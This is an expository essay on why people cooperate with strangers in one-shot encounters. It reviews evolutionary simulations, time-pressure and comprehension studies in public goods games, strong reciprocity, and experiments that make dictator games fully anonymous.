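When everyone plays tit-for-tat, Hesitant Grim does badly. But tit-for-two-tats does as well as tit-for-tat against cooperators and much better against Hesitant Grim, so it can spread. Once it is common, an agent does best by defecting in the first round, because nobody retaliates against a single defection.

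At the start of these simulations, 95% of the agents played tit-for-tat whenever the cue suggested a lasting relationship. One-shot cooperation still fell well below its starting level in all 750 combinations and virtually disappeared in most of them. Agents came to defect in the first round even with strong evidence that the relationship would last.

Zefferman concluded that repetition does not reliably lead to cooperation. The *folk theorem*, a well-known result in game theory, implies that almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable in a long enough game if players withhold cooperation from anyone who departs from it. Different groups could therefore have settled into different customs. If so, people would have done best to learn the customs of the group they were born into, instead of being generous everywhere.

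### What Delton and Krasnow conceded

In their reply, Delton and Krasnow said that their model predicts all of Zefferman's results. Where tit-for-two-tats is common, defecting first is the best move even for an agent who is certain that the relationship will last, so such an agent loses nothing by mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-shot encounter. Delton and Krasnow had assumed that reciprocity exists and examined what uncertainty adds to it. They had not claimed that one-shot cooperation would evolve in every population.

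This is a good answer to the results with Hesitant Grim. It is weaker against DIMAS, because an agent who is certain of a lasting relationship still does best to cooperate from the start. The error therefore lowers the agent's payoff, but by too little to justify much generosity towards strangers. When Zefferman removed the cues, so that agents knew nothing about how long an encounter would last, 250 combinations of payoffs and relationship lengths remained. In the long run, a population would spend more time cooperating from the start than not in 163 of them with the original strategies, in 106 with DIMAS, and in none with tit-for-two-tats and Hesitant Grim.

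Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how people treat a stranger who fails to cooperate at the first meeting, which experiments can test. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes changed a player's choice. In games where cooperation could be stable, successful players did not retaliate for a first defection, and many returned to cooperating after punishing a partner. This favours the critics, although a defection is easier to forgive when it may have been an accident.

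However, partners outside the laboratory can leave. Raihani and Bshary suggest that the main penalty for a bad start may be losing the chance of a good relationship, rather than getting stuck in a bad one. The head of department in the taxi example can hire another candidate instead of punishing the traveller for ten rounds. A bad start is then a serious mistake again, unless good partners are easy to replace.

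### Whether the generosity is a bias

Delton and colleagues described their agents as cooperating "irrationally", and many readers took the model to show that evolution produces a biased mind. In *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) found instead that the evolved behaviour matches that of an unbiased, rational agent.

In the hand calculation, an agent who cares only about payoffs and knows there is a 16% chance of ten rounds will cooperate, because the expected payoff is 4.88 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Believing that an encounter is *probably* one-shot is therefore not a reason to defect. Agents in the first set of simulations had beliefs as accurate as their cues allowed, so their generosity did not depend on a mistake about the odds.

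When Zimmermann and Efferson also let agents change their behaviour as they learned more about how long a relationship would last, one-shot reciprocity did not reliably evolve. This is similar to the problem with forgiveness, since people who can adjust later have less need to get the first move right.

If the generosity is a rational response to uncertainty about meeting again, it should disappear when the uncertainty does. In the earlier example, even if relationships last 100 rounds, the threshold is a 0.5% chance of meeting again. Two anonymous online workers have a much smaller chance than that of knowingly meeting again, so the error-cost argument cannot explain their cooperation unless they fail to act on what they have been told.

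Delton and colleagues think it quite likely that people can truthfully say they believe the experimenter while another part of the mind, which they cannot inspect, treats the encounter differently. For example, assurances of anonymity often fail to make people more selfish, whereas a procedure that visibly guarantees anonymity does. On this view the mismatch account is still needed, because people discount a kind of announcement that their ancestors never heard.

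The theory can therefore explain one-shot cooperation in daily life without any bias, but it needs a bias to explain cooperation in laboratory games. Zimmermann and Efferson add that their results are hard to reconcile with experiments in which irrelevant hints of being watched made people more generous. An unbiased mind would ignore such hints. However, Raihani and Bshary note that some of these experiments have failed to replicate.

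### When repetition alone fails

In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr go further than Zefferman. They argue that repetition cannot explain one-shot cooperation because it cannot explain cooperation even when encounters are repeated.

Unlike the donation game, their model lets people choose how much to give. Suppose two players have 100 tokens each. One gives the other any number of them, and the experimenter doubles the gift. The other then responds with a gift of their own, which the experimenter also doubles. A player's strategy is an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift.

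*Escalators* give more than the partner just gave, until both give everything. *De-escalators* give less, until neither gives anything. *Ambiguous reciprocators* give more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. For example, a player might give 30 after a partner gives nothing and 90 after a partner gives 100, with responses rising evenly in between. Two such players end up giving 75 each.

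In simulations of 40 groups of 24 people, where partners met 100 times, escalators often took over at first. But once everyone gives 100 tokens, an escalator's response to smaller gifts no longer matters, so it can change by chance over the generations. Suppose an ambiguous reciprocator arrives and gives 90 tokens. If the escalator then gives 6 fewer, the newcomer saves 10 tokens but loses 12, because gifts are doubled. If the escalator gives only 4 fewer, the newcomer loses 8 and comes out ahead.

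Ambiguous reciprocators therefore spread once the escalators have become too tolerant. De-escalators displace them in turn, and cooperation collapses. Increasing the meetings from 100 to 1,000 or quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them made little difference. Repetition alone sustained cooperation only when the researchers left ambiguous strategies out of the model. They consider this omission unjustified, since such strategies only require remembering the partner's last gift.

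### Adding competition between groups

Some theorists instead explain one-shot cooperation by competition between groups. Selfish people do better than cooperators within a group, but groups with many cooperators defeat or outlast groups with few. Efferson and colleagues modelled this too, with one-shot encounters inside and between groups, and cooperation again usually failed.

Group competition by itself worked only when few people moved between groups, the richer group was very likely to win a contest, and people moved before playing the game rather than after it. Those who moved afterwards took their gains with them, sometimes to a group that might become a rival. Cooperative groups also gained less when they competed against their own offshoots, which were just as cooperative.

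When partners within a group met repeatedly and groups also competed, cooperation within groups often survived in conditions where neither mechanism sustained it alone. Repetition gave rise to cooperative groups, and competition removed some of the groups where cooperation had started to decay. This happened even though differences between groups made up only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies. Towards outsiders, people evolved to open with small gifts and de-escalate.

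The researchers compared these predictions with the behaviour of the Ngenika and Perepka, two horticultural groups who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Two players each received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour, and played a single round of the game. Each knew the other's group but not their identity. The second player had to decide in advance what to give in response to each amount the first might offer.

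The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high when the partner belonged to the player's own group, and the odds of a larger gift in response were nearly five times as high. Responders tended to escalate with members of their own group and de-escalate with outsiders. Only the model that combined repetition with competition reliably predicted this pattern.

Many theories predict favouritism towards one's own group, so the evidence for this theory comes mainly from how people responded to gifts of different sizes. The experiment is a single test in two societies, and each society's customs might have produced the same responses. The theory also explains less about help between people with no group in common, such as a tourist and a hotel receptionist.

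The theory still relies on the mismatch account. Encounters within a group are always repeated in the combined model, so Efferson and colleagues had to assume that people carry the resulting strategies over to one-shot games with members of their own group. They accept that a psychology based on repeated encounters may be necessary to explain one-shot cooperation, but they deny that repetition alone could have produced it. The error-cost argument could therefore still be right about what uncertainty adds, if something else has already made reciprocity stable.

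### From meeting again to being watched

The chance of meeting again explains kindness to a stranger, but not the honesty of someone who finds a wallet and will never meet its owner. To explain that honesty, the argument has to apply to the chance of being seen. Delton and colleagues did not model this, but they suggest that the argument does apply, since people can also be wrong about whether anyone will observe them. Raihani and Bshary extend the idea to bystanders and to people who hear about an act through gossip.

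As with a calculating cheat, refusing to help is better only if the chance of being seen is smaller than the sacrifice of helping divided by the loss of reputation from being seen. A calculating person would have to work out these odds on every occasion, whereas evolution could have produced people who behave as if someone is watching unless they have overwhelming evidence that no one is.

Delton and colleagues expect reputation to strengthen their result, because a person who is seen cheating may lose many partners instead of one. Reputation also makes forgiveness less of a problem, since one lenient victim cannot restore a cheat's standing with everyone else. But this requires observers to think worse of someone who refuses to help a stranger. If they expect everyone to treat strangers warily, as people in Zefferman's Hesitant Grim populations would, a person loses nothing by being seen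 to refuse.

People can also be surer that they are alone than that they will never meet a particular person again. Delton and colleagues point out that as long as two people are alive, they can never be sure they have met for the last time. But someone behind a locked door who assumes nobody is watching may be right 999 times in 1,000.

Reputation could explain help in such a situation only if the loss of reputation were more than 1,000 times as large as the sacrifice, or if people gave too little weight to the locked door. They may do so if the human mind evolved in camps where privacy was rare and news travelled quickly, but that is the mismatch account again, and the simulations don't test it.

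## Habit or preference: cooperation by people who know they are anonymous

People who play one-shot games online have practically no chance of knowingly meeting their partner again, and the instructions state this. Many cooperate anyway. Delton and colleagues suspect that, at some level, people disbelieve the instructions. Two other accounts assume that players know they are anonymous.

On one account, these players cooperate out of habit. Cooperating usually benefits them in daily life, so they do it without considering whether this case is an exception. On the other account, they prefer to cooperate as long as others do too, even though they know it leaves them with less money.

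Suppose Ann and Cara each give half their money to a group of strangers in an experiment, and someone then shows them that they would have earned more by keeping it all. Ann says she hadn't thought of that and will keep it next time. Cara says she already knew. If people cooperate out of habit, most cooperators are like Ann, and if they cooperate out of preference, most are like Cara.

### Habits that follow people into the laboratory

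David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed the habit account in 2012 as the *social heuristics hypothesis*. It holds that people develop a heuristic, or rule of thumb, of cooperating or cheating by default, depending on which benefits them in daily life. Careful thought then adjusts their behaviour to the situation. In an anonymous one-shot game defecting always earns more, so thinking should push people towards defection whatever their default.

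The error-cost argument describes a person who judges that an encounter is probably one-shot but cooperates in case that judgment is wrong, whereas a person with a cooperative habit cooperates without making any judgment.

If habits work this way, a change in the rules people live under should change how they treat strangers afterwards. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to produce such a change in under twenty minutes. They had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a series of partners. Some sessions used rules that favoured cooperation and others used rules that favoured defection:

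| | Cooperative rules | Uncooperative rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Payoff to each if both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Payoff to each if both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff to a lone defector | 5 | 6 |
| Immediate gain from cheating a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Average later loss if the partner never cooperates again | 21 | 0.4 |

The last row is the loss of 3 per round (earning 1 instead of 4) multiplied by the average number of rounds still to come, which is 7 under the first rules and 1/7 under the second. As expected, most people learned to cooperate under the first rules and to defect under the second.

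Everyone then played four anonymous one-shot games, knowing nothing about how their new partners had behaved. People who had played under the cooperative rules were more generous. As dictators they gave away 22.7% of the money, compared with 9.5% for the others. When a partner had trusted them with money, they returned 33.7% of the tripled sum, compared with 22.1%. Greater wealth cannot explain their generosity, because they finished the opening stage with slightly less money than the others, who had started with a larger sum.

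Dictators do not need to guess what the recipient will do, because the recipient makes no decision. But people who had spent twenty minutes among defectors might have concluded that the other students were selfish and deserved little. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran an online version with 237 Americans, in which the recipients had not taken part in the earlier games and the dictators knew this. Dictators gave 27.4% after playing under cooperative rules and 16.5% after playing under uncooperative ones.

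In a second experiment, with 122 new subjects, the cooperative rules also led people to pay more afterwards to punish a stranger who had been selfish to somebody else. People who had been under those rules were also more likely to agree, in a survey, that most people can be trusted.

The researchers tested whether habit was responsible by giving subjects three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Mark and Adam's ages add up to 28, Mark is 20 years older, and the subject has to give Adam's age. The tempting answer is 8, but the right one is 4. Among the 65 people in the first experiment who got at least one puzzle wrong, the earlier rules had a clear effect on generosity. Among the 31 who got them all right, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

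This is the best evidence so far for the first premise of the argument from reputation, that much conduct comes from habit. It gives weaker support to the fifth premise, that people find it hard to keep a separate habit for unseen cases. Those who stopped to think seem to have dropped the earlier rules once they no longer applied, as Hume's knave would. But that group had only 31 people, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

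The experiment also had no group that skipped the first stage, so it cannot show whether the cooperative rules made people more generous or the uncooperative rules made them less so. The habit may be short-lived. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two experiments by others in which the rules changed from favouring cooperation to ruling it out. Cooperation was higher at first but soon fell to a very low level. In a different experiment, however, time spent in a highly competitive market made people care less about fairness, and the change lasted.

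### Deciding in a hurry

If cooperation is a habit that people correct by thinking, those who have to decide quickly should cooperate more than those who have time to reflect. Rand, Greene and Nowak tested this with a public goods game. Students in groups of four each received $4 and decided how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each student got back half of their own contribution. Half the students had to decide within ten seconds, and the other half had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding.

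The hurried students gave 49% of their money on average and the others 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The article reported a larger gap of 15 points because the researchers had left out everyone who missed the time limit. About half of the hurried students had missed it.

In the largest replication of the experiment, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Hurried students gave 0.37 percentage points less than students who had to wait, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more. When the researchers left out people who broke the time limits, as the original study did, hurried students gave 10.37 points more.

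The second figure is misleading because leaving people out can create a gap by itself. Suppose a third of people naturally decide fast and give 70% of their money, while two thirds decide slowly and give 58%. The overall average is 62%. If an experiment puts half of them under time pressure and drops those who are too slow, only the fast deciders remain in that half, and they give 70%. In the other half, the fast deciders can wait the required ten seconds, so nearly everyone stays in and the average is still 62%. This produces an eight-point gap, although the time limit hasn't changed anybody's decision.

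Counting everyone avoids this problem but makes a real effect harder to detect. Two thirds of the students told to hurry took longer than ten seconds, so they may not have felt much time pressure. If time pressure had raised giving by five points among the third who obeyed, and not at all among the rest, the average would have risen by less than two points, and the results do not rule out a rise that small.

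Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants that used several methods to make people rely on intuition. Intuition made people more cooperative, but only in games where selfishness was always the most profitable choice, as the hypothesis predicts. Time pressure alone had a small effect, which Bouwmeester and colleagues put at 1.3 points in the studies that counted all participants.

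The results also seem to have depended on who did the research. *Is intuition really cooperative?* notes that independent groups ran 12 of the 27 time-limit experiments in Rand's meta-analysis, and that none of the 12 found more cooperation under time pressure. The article then reports an independent experiment that did. But in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) started the ten-second clock while people were still reading the instructions, so that nobody could think beforehand. Cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was then 11 points lower than among people who had to wait thirty seconds. More of the hurried people failed the comprehension test and dropped out, but those dropouts would have had to be unusually generous to cancel the result.

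When researchers later pooled about 80 experiments and counted every participant, intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 points. Without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, the effect was about one point. People who read such instructions may guess that the experimenter wants them to be kind. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 22 studies with more than 12,000 subjects and found that the effect of intuition on giving money away in general was very close to zero.

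On this evidence, deciding quickly makes people only slightly more cooperative, if at all. That counts against the idea that most cooperators are like Ann and would keep their money if they thought for a few seconds. It is weaker evidence against habit in general, since ten seconds of thought may not undo a habit of thirty years, and some habits persist however long people think.

### Outrage when nobody is watching

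A subtler test is whether concern for reputation still affects what people do when they have no reputation to gain. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, other players could see what people did, and fewer people punished selfishness when they could also show their trustworthiness by sharing money. If people keep their public habits in private, the same pattern should appear when nobody can see.

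Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, looked for such a habit in anonymous one-shot experiments with online workers. They give the example of an office worker who cannot donate to a colleagues' collection for the homeless because of a meeting. Later the worker sees a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. No colleague is there, so rebuking the stranger would not improve the worker's reputation. But if the worker is used to thinking about how things look at the office, having missed the collection may make the insult seem worse and a rebuke more tempting.

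In seven experiments with 8,440 subjects, people learned that somebody had behaved selfishly and reported how outraged they felt. Those who had not been able to share money with a third person beforehand reported more outrage than those who had. In four experiments with 6,076 subjects, people could pay to punish the selfish person, and they did so more often when they had not been able to share.

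Jordan and Rand think people often assume their reputation is at stake without checking whether it is. Checking takes effort, because an observer may be out of sight, and it can make a poor impression, as in the envelope game.

This explanation fits well with the finding that people who tended to rely on intuition responded more strongly than reflective people to the chance to share when they punished anonymously, but not when their reputation was at stake. One would expect this if everyone attends to reputation when it matters, but only less reflective people do so when it doesn't. Reflective people's outrage, however, depended on the chance to share as much as anyone else's. Feeling outraged in a questionnaire costs no money, so perhaps nobody has a reason to correct that reaction.

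People who have just refused to share may also punish less because they would feel like hypocrites. Jordan and Rand found some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, by looking at whether the chance to share also reduced outrage and punishment among the kind of people who do share. But people who have shared may punish less because they feel they have already done enough. Together, these two feelings, each in a different group, could produce the same pattern without any concern for reputation.

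Evidence also suggests that punishing on moral grounds takes thought. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes an experiment in which people who played a prisoner's dilemma while doing a distracting task punished defectors less than people who could concentrate. If punishment were mainly a habit, distraction should have left it unchanged or increased it.

### Stating in advance what one would give

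The rival account is strong reciprocity, whose advocates include Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr. They need to show that people really want to cooperate with others who cooperate. *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* (2002) reports that this preference can produce almost universal cooperation where purely selfish people would not cooperate at all.

What someone gives in a public goods game does not reveal their preference, since it depends on what they expect from others. A person who gives nothing may be selfish, or may be willing to match others and expect them to give nothing. To separate the two, experimenters ask each player for a *contribution schedule*. The player states how much they would give if the others gave 0 on average, how much if they gave 1, and so on up to the maximum. In a game where each player has 10 tokens, the answers of three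 people might look like this:

| If the others give on average | Ben gives | Cara gives | Dora gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

If the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it among four players, each token a player puts in brings that player back 0.4 tokens, whatever the others do. A player who cares only about money should therefore answer 0 in every row, as Ben does. Cara and Dora are *conditional cooperators*. People like Cara, who gives less than the others in every row after the first, are one reason cooperation tends to dwindle when a group plays repeatedly. Researchers often summarise a schedule by its slope, as *The determinants of trust* does with large samples from six countries. Ben's slope is 0, Cara's is 0.7 and Dora's is 1.

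We can also use Cara's schedule to predict what she will give when she has to decide without knowing what the others gave. If she expects them to give 5, she should give 3. If she gives 8, something besides her stated preference is influencing her choice.

Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, used such predictions to compare habit and preference in the same people. Their 3,653 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, played an anonymous one-shot game in groups of four. Some played a *provision* game, in which each person could put up to 10 tokens of their own into a shared pot. Others played a *maintenance* game, in which the pot already held 40 tokens and each person could take out up to 10. The payoffs are identical, because leaving a token in the pot has the same effect as adding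 one, but the games differ in the way that giving to a charity differs from not stealing from it.

| | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens put or left in the pot | 6.63 | 6.09 |
| Average expected from others | 5.96 | 5.05 |
| Average predicted from schedules and expectations | 5.76 | 5.56 |
| Conditional cooperators | 63% | 52% |
| People who would never give anything | 2% | 4% |

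The researchers also set time limits, and more people obeyed them than in the replication. In the first of two studies, 94% of the hurried participants answered within ten seconds, and they gave about as much as those who had to wait. In the second study, which had a five-second limit, hurried people in the maintenance game left less in the pot than people who had to wait, so their first impulse was apparently to take. In the provision game, hurrying did not change the average contribution, though fewer hurried people gave nothing (0.8% compared with 4.8%). That last result slightly supports the social heuristics hypothesis.

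All these differences are small compared with the amount of cooperation that remained. People who had to wait still gave 67% of their tokens in the provision game and left 63% in the maintenance game. The social heuristics hypothesis, in which thinking reveals selfishness as the better choice, does not easily explain so much cooperation among people who had time to think. Schedules and expectations explained it better, predicting 87% of the average contribution in one game and 91% in the other. For 57% of individuals, the prediction was within one token of what they gave.

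These figures are good evidence that most cooperators are like Cara, but weaker evidence that people's schedules cause their contributions. On average, people gave more than they expected from others and more than their own schedules implied. Even among the few who said they would never give anything, actual contributions rose with what they expected others to give. The correlation was 0.68, about the same as for conditional cooperators. Perhaps they didn't understand the game until they filled in the schedule. Or perhaps they gave first and then supposed that others would do the same, as the students in Manson and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. If many people form their expectations this way, predictions based on those expectations are bound to look accurate.

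A schedule also cannot show where a preference came from. A woman who has always returned favours without asking why would fill it in the same way as one who has thought hard about fairness.

### Whether players understand the game

The more basic objection is that many contributors are confused, rather than acting from habit or kindness. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play public goods games with computers as partners. The players knew their partners were computers, which can't be treated fairly or made better off. Yet many gave more when the computers gave more. A contribution schedule that rises with others' contributions is therefore poor evidence of kindness. The players might think that matching the others is how to make money.

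Confusion could also explain why cooperation declines over repeated rounds, if players gradually learn that giving loses them money. The usual explanation is that conditional cooperators cut back when they see others giving less than they do. The two are hard to tell apart because experimenters usually show players both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, showed people one kind of information or the other, and concluded that learning mattered more.

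In 2024 Guangrong Wang and colleagues published a reply titled *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Players had to answer ten questions about the game correctly before they could start. Afterwards the researchers asked them how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the other members gave 30 units in total. Only 2.5% of players in one study and 4% in the other got this wrong.

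Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, were not persuaded. Wang and colleagues had also asked players Burton-Chellew's question, whether the amount a player should give to earn the most depends on what the others give. It does not, but 74% of players got this wrong, even after passing the quiz. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people think their own choice can influence the others within the same round. People who believe this give because they expect something back, not out of generosity.

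Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the shorter instructions of earlier studies, so it is impossible to tell whether the quiz reduced confusion. In an experiment with 2,042 people that Fosgaard and Wengström had worked on, about 40% failed a similar question after a quiz, and confused people filled in noticeably different schedules.

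The British participants in Isler and colleagues' study were often confused too. Only 44% of those in the provision game knew which choice would earn them the most, compared with 62% in the maintenance game. Those who knew gave an average of 6.13 of their ten tokens, compared with 6.61 among those who didn't. Confusion therefore raises contributions, but only by about half a token, and people who knew what they were giving up still gave most of their money.

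Other studies have also found substantial cooperation among people who understood the game. In the 21-laboratory replication, 2,304 people passed a test of whether they understood what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. Among those who also had to wait before deciding, the average contribution ranged from 44% of their money in a Spanish laboratory to 85% in a Hungarian one. In Capraro's pooled prisoner's dilemmas, where everyone had passed a comprehension test, the cooperation rate was close to one half.

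A person can pass such a test and still hold the odd belief that Strømland and colleagues describe, but that belief would have to be very common to account for contributions of this size. Confusion explains the exact shape of people's schedules and the decline over repeated rounds better than it explains why people give at all.

### Fehr and Henrich's case against the mismatch account

If people do want to cooperate with cooperators, we still need to explain where that preference came from. The mismatch account treats it as a leftover from life in small groups. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich argued against this account in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003).

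A common objection to the habit account is that our ancestors did meet strangers. Some critics add that a person who treated a hostile visitor like an old friend could be killed, so evolution should have made people good at telling strangers from friends.

The second point is that people can tell one-shot, unobserved encounters from repeated or observed ones. Subjects cooperate more with a partner they will keep than with a series of strangers, and in ultimatum games they hold out for larger offers when future partners will learn what they accepted.

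Chimpanzees also live for years among familiar animals, but they do not cooperate with strangers when doing so leaves them worse off. Living in a small group therefore cannot be enough to produce the human preference for such cooperation.

The second argument is the most common, but it works against only the crudest version of the mismatch account. The agents in Delton and colleagues' simulations could usually tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones, and they were still generous to strangers.

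The argument is stronger against the idea that people never check whether their reputation is at stake. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's game, players helped less than half as much once their public score was about to become useless. People acting purely from habit would have kept helping as before. Habit might explain the behavior of the donors who kept helping, about a third of the total, but the others were paying attention to whether their score still mattered.

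The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to answer, because the human preference evidently depends on something other apes lack. Gossip is an obvious candidate. If gossip is the difference, the comparison counts against repeated encounters as the explanation, but reputation could still explain the preference.

### How a preference could come from reputation

The two accounts conflict over what goes on in people's minds. According to the original social heuristics hypothesis, people who cooperate in anonymous games want money and make a mistake. Evidence from time limits and comprehension tests suggests that this describes only a minority of them. The wallet experiment is consistent with that finding, because an employee who emails the owner of a lost wallet has to read a business card and write a message, which leaves plenty of time to reconsider.

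The habit and preference accounts need not conflict as explanations of how people came to cooperate when anonymous. Peysakhovich and Rand think the opening games changed what their subjects wanted, rather than leading them to make a mistake. They point to the dictators, who had no partner's choice to misjudge. On this reading, rules that reward cooperation teach people to value it, and people then act on that value even where cooperation earns no reward. Cara can truthfully say that she gave because she wanted to, and she may want to because she grew up where generous people were well treated.

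Advocates of strong reciprocity have resisted this step. The 2002 article *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* says that no leading theory, including indirect reciprocity and costly signalling, can explain the preference as a trait that benefits its owner. It proposes competition between groups with different customs instead. The claim is too strong if people cannot easily limit a preference to the occasions when it benefits them. A taste for fairness that wins a person good partners for forty years may benefit her overall, even though it also makes her return a few lost wallets when nobody is watching. The article would be right if she lost more from such a taste in private than she gained from it in public, but nobody has measured either over a lifetime.

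Because they think rewards shape preferences, Peysakhovich and Rand expect people to treat anonymous strangers well in societies where courts, employers and neighbours reliably reward cooperation, and badly in societies where they do not. Their own experiment cannot show this, since it lasted minutes and did not track participants afterwards. They also mention a finding by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon that does not fit the prediction neatly. Africans whose ancestors came from the areas hit hardest by the slave trade trust other people less today, more than a century after the trade ended. Distrust made sense when a neighbour might sell you into slavery. Its persistence suggests that families or communities pass such attitudes on, and that these attitudes change only slowly when conditions improve.

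## What happens when the audience is removed

The explanations of one-shot cooperation lead to different predictions about how people will act when nobody can learn what they did. People who deliberately cooperate for the sake of their reputation should stop as soon as they are sure that no one will find out. People who cooperate out of habit should carry on at first, then cut back slowly or only in part as they notice that the usual rewards are missing. People who prefer to treat others decently should hardly change.

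The mismatch account also predicts that even a picture of a pair of eyes might make people more generous, if the mind pays more attention to signs that others are present than to an experimenter's assurances of anonymity.

| Explanation | If observers really disappear | If a picture of eyes appears but nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated reputation | Cooperation collapses | No effect |
| Habit | Cooperation falls slowly or in part | Perhaps a small rise, if the eyes call a public habit to mind |
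| Misapplied reciprocity | Cooperation falls only if the place feels private | Cooperation rises |
| Preference | Little change | No effect |

Few studies remove every observer. If removing an audience also changes something else, a fall in cooperation may have nothing to do with reputation.

### Hiding dictators from the researcher

The usual dictator game hides the players from each other but lets the researcher see who gave what. According to *The effect of conversation on altruism*, dictators in a meta-analysis of 131 studies gave away 28% of their money on average, with gifts clustered at nothing and at half.

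The economist Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues suspected that some of this generosity was for the researcher's benefit. In their double-blind experiment, a paid subject handed each of 14 people an unmarked envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only blank slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a cardboard box, kept as many bills as they liked, and left a total of ten bills or slips in the envelope for a stranger in another room. All the envelopes then felt equally thick, and a stranger who got ten blanks could not tell whether the giver had received any money.

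In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers could not trace each choice, two thirds of the 36 dictators gave away none of their $10, two gave half and one gave $9. In an earlier game for the same amount, run by Robert Forsythe and colleagues with traceable choices, 79% gave something and 20% gave half. The sharp drop in giving looks like what calculated reputation predicts, and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give mainly out of concern for what others think of them.

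But the two games also had different instructions. Forsythe's described the money as "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which suggests that both players had some claim to it. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) kept the description of the game nearly the same and varied whether the researcher could tell how much each dictator gave. In one version the researcher paid each dictator and so knew the amount. In another, dictators put the recipient's cash into identical boxes and dropped these into a common bin. Hiding the dictators' choices did not reduce giving, which was slightly higher in the hidden version.

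The average gifts in these studies, which Bolton and colleagues collected, suggest that the description of the game matters a good deal:

| Game for $10 | How the instructions described it | Who could link gifts to givers | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | A sum provisionally shared by the pair | The researcher | $2.33 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, sale | A seller names a price that the buyer must pay | The researcher | $2.67 |
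| Hoffman and colleagues, sale after a quiz | The same, but the seller won the role in a quiz | The researcher | $1.25 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, double blind | Leaving money in an envelope | Nobody | $0.92 |
| Bolton and colleagues, four versions pooled | A game in which one player chooses a division | The researcher in three versions, nobody in the fourth | $1.35 |

When people won their money in a quiz, their gifts fell by more than half, although the researcher could still see what they gave. People who cared only about the researcher's opinion might behave this way if they thought nobody would blame a winner for keeping the prize. But the result also fits a preference for fairness, since most people think a winner deserves more.

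EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes how Hoffman, McCabe and Smith later removed the secrecy in steps. The first version kept the monitor and the blank envelopes, and the second removed both. In the third, the researcher recorded who had given what, out of sight of the other subjects. In the fourth, dictators filled in a form and collected their money from the researcher in person. Gifts rose with each version, though most of the individual increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

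Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, thought that differences in method had muddled the earlier results. They made the same change in anonymity in three of the most common games and found no significant effect in any of them. Whether the researcher knows what each person chose therefore seems to matter less than the first double-blind results suggested, though it may still matter a little. An elaborate precaution such as the cardboard box may also hint that the researcher expects people to keep the money.

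### The recipient as the last observer

Even in a double-blind game, recipients know how the game works and can see that somebody treated them badly. Dictators might give to avoid that, although nobody could identify them. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this by picking recipients at random from British telephone directories and posting them the gifts. Some letters included the game's instructions, while others contained only money, so those recipients did not know they were in an experiment or that anyone could have given them more.

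| | Recipient gets the instructions | Recipient gets only the money |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators who kept all £10 | 21 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| Average gift | £1.03 | £0.94 |

These results are almost the same as each other and as those of the original double-blind game. Here neither the partner, the other subjects nor the researcher could link a gift to its giver, and half the recipients could not even judge the gift. More than a third of the dictators still gave something, and those who did gave a quarter of the money on average. Koch and Normann distinguish shame, which needs an onlooker, from guilt, which does not, and think only inner motives like guilt can explain the remaining gifts. But with only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in how many people gave.

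The motive behind the remaining gifts is not very strong. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that people in completely anonymous dictator games still share in about 40% of cases. When they combined anonymity with larger sums and money that dictators had earned themselves, 97% of dictators kept everything, according to Buchanan (2017) in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*. Since earning the right to divide the money reduces gifts even when the researcher is watching, secrecy can't fully explain this result.

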